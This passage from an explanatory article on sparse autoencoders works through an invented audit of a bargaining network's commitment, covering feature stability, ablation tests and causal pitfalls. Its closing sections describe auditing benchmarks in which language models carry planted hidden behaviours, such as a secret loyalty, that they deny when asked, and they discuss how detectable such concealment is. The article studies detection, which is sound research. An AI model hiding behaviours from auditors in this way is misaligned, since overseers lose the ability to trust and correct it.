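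Overlap between directions in the same dictionary is one warning sign. The correct directions in the example are perpendicular, while the wrong pair has a cosine of 0.53. For real dictionaries, Jedryszek and Crook computed a measure from *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. In their ordinary TopK SAEs it was 0.043 at $k = 40$ and 0.035 at $k = 320$, about what random directions would give. The higher value at $k = 40$ would fit with more mixing at the sparser setting, although real features may not be perpendicular.

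### Agreement inherited from the starting weights

SAEs trained from the same seed, as the Gemma Scope SAEs were, can agree for reasons that have even less to do with the network. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released those SAEs, lists matching features across neighbouring layers as an open problem. The shared seed may have inflated one group's results on this task.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect on Pythia-70M rather than Gemma Scope. They trained ordered SAEs on two different text datasets. When the two SAEs had the same seed, their latents came in almost exactly the same order, and the average cosine was 0.8. With different seeds, the orders agreed less and the average cosine was lower. They think the later latents change little during training, and their comparisons with the starting weights support this. A latent that stays near its starting point will match its counterpart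 in any run with the same seed, whatever text or layer the SAE is trained on.

The inspector can check for this by comparing each trained latent with its starting direction. If the two are still close, a match between dictionaries trained from the same seed is not useful evidence. Frequent matches between latents with the same index number are another warning sign.

### Choosing between one stabilised dictionary and several ordinary ones

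A stabilised SAE is the better choice when people need a common vocabulary. If several teams want to label latents once and keep using those labels after the next training run, their main requirement is a dictionary that comes out nearly the same each time. Latents built from the data suit this purpose, and sharing the cluster centres does no harm here.

An inspector who has to vouch for a single latent should probably begin with several ordinary SAEs, because their disagreements can show her which latents to doubt. A low-offer latent that appears in only three of ten dictionaries deserves suspicion, and a method designed to make the dictionaries agree could hide that. Ordinary SAEs also take less compute to train. She would need at least two ConSDL dictionaries to measure their agreement, and she could train 16 to 20 TopK SAEs with the same compute.

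She should change more than the seed between runs, because agreement only rules out errors caused by something she varied. When Wang and colleagues trained the two SAEs for Pythia-70M on different text datasets, agreement fell by a further 0.1 to 0.2. Dictionary size can matter more than the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, only 59 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 512 had a match in every larger dictionary. Far more had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with a different seed.

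Stabilised SAEs are useful to her later, as a check using a method with different weaknesses. Suppose the low-offer latent appears in TopK SAEs at several values of $k$, in a ReLU SAE, and in a data-anchored SAE trained on other text with its own cluster centres. A wrong $k$ or a shared starting point would then be unlikely to explain the latent. Absorption would still be possible because all of these methods reward sparse codes, so she would still have to search for low offers that do not activate the latent.

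## How to test whether a feature governs a decision

Suppose the low-offer latent passes all these comparisons: it appears in dictionaries of different types and sizes, and the inspector has also found the latents that absorb its exceptions. She knows that SAEs trained on the bargaining network reliably find this direction, but she doesn't know whether the network uses it to reject offers. To find out, she has to change the latent and see what happens to the decision.

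A latent is necessary for a rejection if switching it off would make the network accept the offer. It is sufficient if switching it on makes the network reject an offer that it would otherwise accept. Neither implies the other. If two latents can each trigger a rejection, each is sufficient but not necessary. If the network rejects only when the price is low and no deadline is near, the price latent is necessary but not sufficient.

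| Test | What the inspector does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | checks whether the latent is active when the network rejects | neither, it only suggests candidates |
| Ablation | removes the latent on low offers | necessity, for the offers she tried |
| Activation | switches the latent on for fair offers | sufficiency, in the contexts she tried |
| Ablation of everything else | keeps the latent and removes the others | sufficiency without help from other latents |

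In each test she should record both the decision and the margin, which is the network's score for "reject" minus its score for "accept". The network accepts with a probability of 0.2 percent at a margin of 6 and 12 percent at a margin of 2. An ablation that lowers the margin from 6 to 2 has removed most of the network's preference for rejecting, although "reject" is still the most likely answer.

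### Correlation with the decision

Researchers usually find candidate latents by correlation, because it needs only a record of which latents were active and what the network did. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that correlation can be a poor guide to the effect of intervening on a latent. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical importance score ranked first among 39 candidates hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first.

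Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing the results, but the pattern holds more widely. They ablated single latents in four models and compared two ways of predicting whether the correct answer would become more or less likely: a linear fit of the output to the latent's activity on the last token, and the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the linear fit in 17 to 35 percent. The linear fit did worse than chance partly because many of the latents are never active on the last token. For those latents it predicts no change, which counts as a wrong answer.

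If two quantities are always equal and the network uses only one of them, both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the other has no effect. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass per message, so the inspector can use it to rank thousands of latents and then actually ablate the highest-ranked ones.

Correlation can also pick out a latent that responds to wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to falsify the claim that certain latents represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the latents, depending on the combination.

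That range includes small effects. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, on one dataset, 45 of the 100 latents responded to the inserted words, but only 23 responded strongly.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents more strictly. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each latent responds to and then wrote counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but had to activate the latent to more than half of its highest value on the reasoning texts. Others paraphrased the reasoning and had to bring the activation below 5 percent of that value. None of the 248 latents qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

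This is strong evidence that comparing two kinds of text doesn't identify a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that no latent represents reasoning, because a few counterexamples can disqualify a latent. A real feature with some absorbed exceptions would therefore fail too.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE might favour wording. Suppose reasoning text always contains a verbal cue with strength 1 in a single direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it is spread over 100 other directions at about 0.1 each. With a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty reduces every value by 0.25 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, while their formula implies that at most 1.4 percent of the squared length of the rest survives. The model is idealised, but it applies to any concept that takes many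 forms and usually appears with the same few words.

The inspector can run the same tests on her latent. She adds "only" and "just" to fair offers to see whether those words alone activate the latent, and has a language model try to rewrite low offers so that it stops activating. If neither test succeeds, the latent probably tracks the price.

### Ablating the latent

To ablate the latent, the inspector multiplies the latent's value by its decoder direction, subtracts the result from the activation, and runs the later layers on what remains. If the network now accepts low offers that it used to reject, the latent was necessary for those rejections.

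She could also set the latent to its average value, or to its value on some other message, and the choice affects the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these options on one scale. It pairs each prompt with a partner that differs only in the property of interest. A component has a dose of +1 at its original value, −1 at its value on the partner, and 0 halfway between. Suppose the low-offer latent has a value of 8 on an offer of 35 and 2 on the same message with an offer of 45. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, but setting it to 0 is a dose of −1.67, well beyond what the fair offer would produce. The two edits are the same only when the latent's value on the partner is 0.

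Another option is to draw the replacement from the latent's own distribution of values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this in two ways, one of which uses nonzero values only where the latent was already active, so the edit never activates it elsewhere.

Any large enough edit might change the network's decisions, whatever it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by comparing the ablation of a block with random changes of the same size in the same place. The inspector can do the same by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the one the ablation removed. If that flips as many decisions as the ablation did, she has learned that the network is fragile at this layer, but not whether its decisions depend on low offers.

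### Activating the latent where it was silent

For the reverse test, she takes fair offers that the network accepts and adds the latent's direction at the strength it would have on a low offer. If the network now rejects them, the latent is sufficient to cause rejection in those contexts.

The strength of an edit affects what the test can show. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient accurately predicted the effect of adding a latent at about its highest natural value. At five times that value, the prediction was off by more than half of the actual effect for most latents, so the network was no longer responding in proportion to the edit. Ma and colleagues added three of their supposed reasoning latents at twice the highest natural value. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They describe the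 effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are large. Edits this strong may have damaged the network, so the drops are poor evidence for or against the latents' role in reasoning.

For a commitment to reject low offers, sufficiency matters more than necessity. The commitment still holds if the network would reject a low offer without the latent, but it fails if the network accepts one while the latent is active. The inspector should therefore run the activation test in as many contexts as she can, including messages with deadlines and threats. Testing for necessity would help her determine whether this latent explains the rejections she has seen.

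### Ablating everything else

She can also keep the latents in her low-offer group unchanged and set all the others to their average values across messages. If the network still rejects low offers and accepts fair ones, her group carries enough information about the price to determine the decision.

Failure is hard to interpret here because the later layers may need other latents just to detect that the message is an offer. Success is also ambiguous if she left in the error term, which may have carried the price to the later layers. Removing it makes success more convincing, but it also makes failure more likely.

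### Carrying the ablation to another dictionary

These tests all use one dictionary. An inspector who relies on a latent's causal role should also check that its match in a second dictionary plays the same role. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often matched latents do in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The procedure has four steps.

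1. Ablate a latent in the first SAE on every token of an image, run the later layers, and record the change $\delta$ in the network's output.
2. Find the latent's partner in an SAE trained from another seed, using one-to-one matching of the decoder directions.
3. Go back to the original activations and ablate the partner instead. The second SAE's own encoder determines how much to subtract. Record the change $\delta'$.
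4. Compare the two changes over all the test images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes this output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, the value it takes when the partner's ablation changes the output in the same direction but only half as much.

For each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched each latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs. A pair has high cosines if its decoder directions and its encoder rows both have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

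| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with high cosines | Pairs that pass | Share of high-cosine pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 59 percent |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 1,038 | 80 percent |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 89 percent |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 79 percent |

All but three of the pairs that passed had high cosines, and those three were in the second row, the setting in which Li developed the test. But between 11 and 41 percent of the high-cosine pairs failed, so a latent can count as shared and still have a partner that does something else.

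With 6,144 latents, 12 percent of all pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41 percent passed at layer 11. Halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised the share to 70 percent. Depth may not be the only reason the layers differed, because the SAEs at layer 6 were very dense, with 552 latents active on each token, compared with 76 in the smaller SAEs at layer 11.

These passes are not due to a lenient test, because no pairs passed in either of two controls. In one, covering 9,600 pairs, the second SAE had random decoder directions. In the other, covering 4,608 pairs, Li gave each latent a different latent's partner.

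To see why a high cosine isn't enough, compare what the two latents subtract at the layer itself. Let $c$ be the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ the firing similarity defined earlier, and $r$ the overall size of the partner's values relative to the first latent's. The error at the layer is then

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose $c = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $r = 1$. The error is then 0.56, more than twice the limit, even though both similarities are high. The best possible $r$ is $c\rho$, which gives an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so a pair can meet the limit of 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.866. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore too low even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs pass, the threshold for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

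The error at the layer is a good substitute for the output test. In the three settings Li had not used for development, it mispredicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, while the fitted cosine thresholds were wrong for 57 to 86. At layer 6 it took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about a second for the output test. However, one pair still agreed at the layer (0.178) and disagreed at the output (0.451) on images Li had not used to find it, so the inspector should still run the output test on the few latents she intends to vouch for.

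Of the 640 sampled latents, 50 passed in all four other SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 in SigLIP and 368 in the smaller layer 11 dictionaries. Combining several latents from the second SAE hardly helped. Even a weighted sum of all its latents, fitted to imitate the first latent's contribution, passed for at most 11 of the low-cosine pairs in each setting. So even if the subspace of the unstable latents is reproducible, the inspector may not be able to carry out the same ablation with a combination of latents from another dictionary.

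All of this evidence comes from vision networks and from ReLU SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so nobody yet knows whether 12 percent or 70 percent is closer to the figure for a language model. The test also adds up the error over all images, so a partner could pass even if it misses the effect on some of them. If it reproduces the effect exactly in most cases but misses those that account for 20 percent of the total squared effect, the error is 0.20 and the pair passes.

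### Pathways the network does not normally use

Ablating or activating a feature can change a decision through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. Unit 1 copies the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always zero but has an output weight of 2. Unit 3 copies the input and has an output weight of 1. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

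Only unit 3 normally affects the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the part of the hidden values that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from the run on 5. This is called activation patching. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3. Unit 1 differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output. Patching along this direction uses that difference to activate unit 2, which is normally dormant but does affect the output when active.

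An ablation test would also be misleading for an SAE latent with the same direction. On an input of 1, subtracting the latent's contribution leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the latent wrongly appears necessary.

To detect the illusion, one removes the part of the direction that does not affect later layers and patches again. In this example, that leaves only unit 2, which is zero for both inputs, so patching it has no effect. One can also check how much the activations normally vary along the remaining part, since they vary little along a dormant pathway.

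Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation of a case in a language model, arguing in part that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the network (recounted in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). This seems right for someone who wants to steer a network. But the inspector wants to know what the network will do when nobody is editing it, and she can't learn that from a pathway that is active only when she edits the network.

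Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since identified a broader problem that doesn't depend on dormant pathways. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Patching along this direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, and on one benchmark its score was typically two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

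Most of the excess came from a training objective that rewarded larger effects. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead largely removed it. An SAE's training ignores the network's output, so its latents don't start with this bias. But an inspector who searches 16,384 latents for the one with the largest effect is also selecting for large effects. She should compare that latent's effect with the effect of patching the whole activation, and treat anything larger as suspicious. This comparison isn't enough on its own, because the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

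### The part of the activation outside the dictionary

The usual ablation leaves the SAE's error term $e$ in place, and the network may encode the price in that term. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its norm, so the error is not just random noise.

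They also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts badly. If the inspector's dictionary badly reconstructs offers with a deadline, a larger one probably will too. The part of the error that isn't linearly predictable may differ in kind from the rest, and a better search for the codes reduced it only very slightly. Some of the error may still be avoidable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing the direction of greatest variation before training improved the reconstruction of the rest, probably because it freed active latents for other uses.

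The inspector can estimate how much of the decision passes through the error term. She takes a low offer and a matched fair offer, and swaps one part of the activation at a time between them. Suppose the margin falls by 8 when she swaps the whole activation, by 5 when she swaps only the low-offer group, by 1 for all the other latents, and by 2 for the error term. For small changes, the effects of the parts should add up to the effect of the whole, as they do here. A quarter of the effect then lies outside the dictionary, so she can't tell what that part depends on. If the parts add up to much more or less than 8, the network combines them nonlinearly and the shares mean little.

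### Components that compensate

Ablation can understate how much a component contributes, because later components sometimes make up for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of different models, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not a reaction to the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. Some later components opposed these neurons' effect even in the unedited network, and their opposition shrank in proportion as the researchers reduced the neurons' signal. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed linearly with it, 52 opposing the neurons' effect and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three levels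 of reduction predicted the effects at levels in between to within about 9 percent of each component's range.

Suppose the low-offer latent adds 5 to the margin for rejection and a later neuron always cancels 40 percent of that. Ablating the latent removes both the 5 and the opposing 2, so the margin falls by 3. That correctly measures the effect of removing the latent, but it underestimates the latent's direct effect on the margin, which is 5.

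The evidence for this account comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words about truth. They tested the linear relationship only within the natural range of values, and the response flattened when they pushed the signal further. In the MambaVision study, compensation likewise depended on what the ablated block had computed rather than on the size of the edit, which is at least consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' view that fixed connections are responsible.

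Redundancy is a more serious problem for the inspector. If two latents can each trigger a rejection, ablating only one won't change the decision, so she might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing the main components and then checking which others have become more important. With ten latents in her group, she could also test all 45 pairs, or all 1,023 non-empty subsets. But if a backup lies outside the group, she can find it only by searching the rest of the dictionary.

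### Several explanations that all pass

More than one explanation may pass every test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

The network was so small that the researchers could try nearly every explanation. They found 85 different circuits that gave the right answers when the rest of the network was deleted. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

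Enlarging each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches for the candidate algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts may overstate the problem for a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. However, Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who claims the problem disappears in large networks should have to demonstrate it.

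The ambiguity matters to the inspector only if the surviving explanations predict different decisions. Suppose that under one explanation the network rejects when it gets less than 40, and under another it rejects when the proposer keeps more than 60. Both predict the same decision for every split of 100 coins between the two parties. But if a broker takes a fee of 10, the proposer keeps 55 and the network gets 35, the first explanation predicts a rejection and the second an acceptance. When two explanations pass all her tests, she should next test a message for which their predictions differ.

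### Rare features and average effects

Even the right intervention can miss a feature's effect if the test averages over too many cases where the feature is inactive. The masking experiment on GPT-2 had this weakness. Removing a latent that is active on 1 token in 100,000 barely changes the average loss, even if it raises the loss on those tokens by 5.

Suppose this latent represents low offers with a threat and is active on only one token across 1,000 messages of 100 tokens each. Ablating it makes the network accept the one offer that came with a threat and leaves the other 999 decisions unchanged. The effect on the average loss is exactly the same as that of ablating a latent that is active on 1 percent of tokens, where its removal raises the loss by a barely measurable 0.005. Yet the first latent determines every rejection of this kind, and a proposer who knows that will send more threats.

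Some shortcuts for estimating causal effects fail completely here, such as multiplying the latent's average value by the network's average sensitivity to it. Suppose the latent is active on one in 100,000 messages, with a value of 10, and the margin is sensitive to it only on those messages, at 0.5 per unit. The average value is 0.0001 and the average sensitivity is 0.000005, so their product is $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The true average effect is 10 × 0.5 / 100,000, or $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 100,000 times larger. The product omits the covariance between value and sensitivity, which arises because the latent is active exactly where the network responds to it. Guo and colleagues derive this term and found it larger than the product of averages for a substantial share of the latents they ablated. Computing the gradient separately for each message, as they do, includes the covariance.

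Published figures on how well ablations transfer don't cover such latents either. Li tested only latents that were active on at least 8 of the 500 images (1.6 percent) in each of two sets.

The inspector can avoid the problem by measuring the effect only where the latent matters. She would need about 30 million tokens of ordinary text to see this latent active 300 times. It is much easier to write 300 low offers with a threat and 300 matched versions without one, then count how many decisions change when she ablates the latent. This works only for combinations she has thought of. For the others, she can search the text for the messages that activate each rare latent most and run the ablation on those before she looks at any average.

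## How sure an inspector can be about a committed decision

The inspector now has a method for each part of the job. To see how sure she can be, suppose she uses these methods to fully inspect the bargaining network. The numbers in this example are invented.

### One inspection from start to finish

The owner says the network rejects every offer below 40 percent and always gives the higher-scoring of its two answers. The inspector trains ten TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer, each with a new seed and a new sample of bargaining messages. She also trains one SAE with 2,048 latents and one with 65,536. Latent 4,071 in the first dictionary is active on low offers, and she picks it as her candidate before opening the other dictionaries. Then she writes 1,000 low offers and 1,000 fair ones in many wordings. The network rejects all the low offers and accepts all the fair ones.

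Latent 4,071 is inactive on 70 of the low offers. She ablates the latents that are active on those offers and finds two more that matter. One responds to phrases such as "a single coin", and the other to low offers that come with a threat.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Dictionaries of the same size with a match for latent 4,071 | 9 of 9 |
| The same for the single-coin latent | 9 of 9 |
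| The same for the threat latent | 4 of 9 |
| Closest match in the dictionary of 2,048 | one latent, tilted towards rude messages |
| Closest matches in the dictionary of 65,536 | two latents, one for companies and one for private individuals |
| Low offers that activate latent 4,071 | 930 of 1,000 |
| Low offers that activate at least one of the three latents | 991 of 1,000 |
| Low offers the network accepts once she ablates all three | 880 of 1,000 |
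| Low offers it accepts after a random edit of the same size | 15 of 1,000 |
| Fair offers it rejects once she activates latent 4,071 | 940 of 1,000 |
| Matches of latent 4,071 whose ablation changes the output in the same way | 7 of 9 |
| Share of the price's effect that passes through the error term | 20 percent |

Most of these results favor the owner. Latent 4,071 appears with more than one seed, and editing the group of three has a large effect that a random edit doesn't. The 120 rejections that remain after the ablation don't weaken the commitment, because it concerns only the outcome.

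The worrying result is in the activation test. Of the 60 fair offers that the network went on accepting, 52 mentioned a deadline, although only 100 of the 1,000 fair offers did. So a deadline may be able to override the low-offer latent. The inspector writes 300 more low offers, all with deadlines. The network rejects every one, but its margin for rejection, usually about 6, falls as low as 1.1. If the owner ever let the network sample its answers instead of taking the higher-scoring one, it would accept an offer with that margin 25 percent of the time. The commitment therefore depends on a setting outside the network, and the inspector has to say so. She writes:

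The network rejected all 1,300 offers below 40 percent in this inspection, with sampling switched off. A latent for low offers reappeared in nine other dictionaries trained the same way. Ablating it together with two related latents reversed 88 percent of the rejections tested, but one of those two latents reappeared in only four dictionaries. About a fifth of the price's effect passes through activity that the dictionary does not describe. Deadlines weaken the rejection. The inspection found no message that overrides it, but this does not rule one out.

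### What nine further dictionaries prove

Nine matches out of nine may sound close to certain. But if the latent's true reappearance probability is $p$, nine matches in a row have probability $p^9$, and this falls to 5 percent only at

$$p = 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.72$$

At 95 percent confidence, the inspector can conclude only that the probability of a dictionary containing the latent is at least about 0.72. A latent at that bound would be missing from more than a quarter of dictionaries. To establish a higher bound $p$, she needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln p$ further dictionaries, all of which must contain the latent.

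| Lower bound at 95 percent confidence | Further dictionaries needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

A single miss is expensive. With eight matches out of nine, the bound drops from 0.72 to 0.57.

These are worst-case figures, and her best guess can be higher. If she initially considered every value of $p$ equally likely, she would now put the probability that the next dictionary contains the latent at 10/11, or about 91 percent.

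The calculation also assumes that she chose the latent before looking at the other dictionaries. Suppose she had instead started with 20 candidates, each with a reappearance probability of 0.72, and reported one that appeared in all nine other dictionaries. Each candidate has a 5 percent chance of matching in all nine, so if the candidates are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Correcting for 20 candidates lowers the bound from 0.72 to 0.51.

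Even 299 dictionaries would show only that one training recipe keeps producing this latent. Absorption could still keep it from activating on "a single coin" in every one of them. The bound also doesn't cover the latent's causal role. However reliably latent 4,071 reappears, an override could come from another latent or from the error term. Most of the remaining doubt about the invented verdict concerns deadlines and the undescribed fifth, so the inspector would do better to use her compute on those.

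### Whether there is one right answer to find

The threat latent is harder to deal with because it helps to explain the network's decisions but appears in only four of the nine dictionaries. How the inspector should treat it depends on what she thinks a dictionary is.

Some researchers think SAEs can and should give the same answer every time. Song, Muhamed and colleagues want evidence of consistency before anyone makes a claim about safety. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that show different mechanisms for the same behaviour can't both be right, and look for training methods that leave only one answer. On this view, the inspector should leave the threat latent out of the verdict until a better SAE finds it reliably. Without it, her group covers 971 of the low offers instead of 991.

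Lewis Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that there is one right set of features to converge on. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but not that everything a network does breaks down into directions that each have a single meaning that humans can understand.

Smith's main argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet does, and tacitly if it only behaves accordingly. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A, the reason for the choice may not be explicitly represented anywhere in the program. He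 also notes that many animals pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours without explicitly representing that goal.

The bargaining network could be like those animals. It might have hundreds of small habits about numbers, tone and types of partner that together lead it to reject nearly every offer below 40. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and said the hypothesis was wrong. He thought one objection had probably been fatal to versions of it from the start: if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept.

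Latent 4,071 still exists and has measurable effects. Smith separates existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and his argument casts doubt only on the guarantees. An inspector can find an explicit representation by searching a dictionary. But if the exception for deadlines is tacit, no latent represents it, so she could read every latent without finding it.

Unstable latents can share a stable subspace, as they did in GPT-2, so she could also make her claim about a subspace instead of a single direction. If a few latents in each of the other five dictionaries together span the threat latent's direction, she can identify the small subspace they share. Her claim would then be easier to reproduce but less specific, and she would have to repeat the causal tests on the whole subspace. Li's results in vision networks suggest that the ablation result may not hold there.

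### Detection without a unique dictionary

Perhaps the inspector doesn't need to settle the question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that a decent approximation of a model's computation may be good enough for goals such as detecting deception, whether or not "true concepts" exist. So they tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

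Classifiers were trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) absent from the training set. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as synonyms for the text's key words.

A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

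This should worry an inspector whose group of latents covers 991 of her own 1,000 offers. The proposer will write different offers, and a linear probe for low offers would probably work better on those. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that early gains from SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

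Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such experiments don't test whether SAEs find crisp concepts or a complete decomposition. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than a linear probe. He is happy to think of SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering with a loose link to the network's mechanisms. He expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability will be useful already. One of the DeepMind researchers also compared SAEs to clustering and thought they could still suggest hypotheses.

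Another commenter in the thread with Marks said that the probe learns what people mean by harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. This point matters more for a commitment, because the inspector's probe has the same problem. A probe trained on the label "below 40 percent" detects low offers as she defines them, but the network might treat an insultingly worded offer of 42 percent as low and a flattering one of 38 percent as fair. She should therefore also train a probe on the network's own decisions and look closely at the messages where the two probes give different results.

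The SAE was useful in the invented inspection as a source of hypotheses. Activating latent 4,071 drew attention to deadlines, and the inspector then used ordinary test messages to measure how much they mattered. Similarly, Smith and colleagues learned from their SAE classifiers that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. They think they would probably have noticed this without SAEs, given more time.

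### Tests on models with planted behaviours

An inspector's methods are easiest to judge on a model in which somebody has hidden something. Marks and colleagues set up such a test in 2025, a blind auditing game in which the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, turned out to be a good baseline for a part of the task where SAEs had at first looked like the best tool. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised. An inspector of the bargaining network should therefore ask for its training records. Searching them for low offers that the network was rewarded for accepting might reveal the deadline exception in an afternoon.

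*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write diverse prompts for the model under investigation. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Those that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audit harder.

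That variation matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that the network has an override, and her audit would find an existing one with probability $d$. If she finds nothing, the probability that there is one anyway is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $d = 0.7$, this probability is 7 percent. With $d = 0.3$, it is 15 percent, not much below the 20 percent she started with. To reduce it to 0.1 percent, her audit would have to catch 99.6 percent of overrides. A benchmark can estimate $d$ only for behaviours like the ones its builders planted, but an owner who wants to hide an exception will use the method that is hardest to detect.

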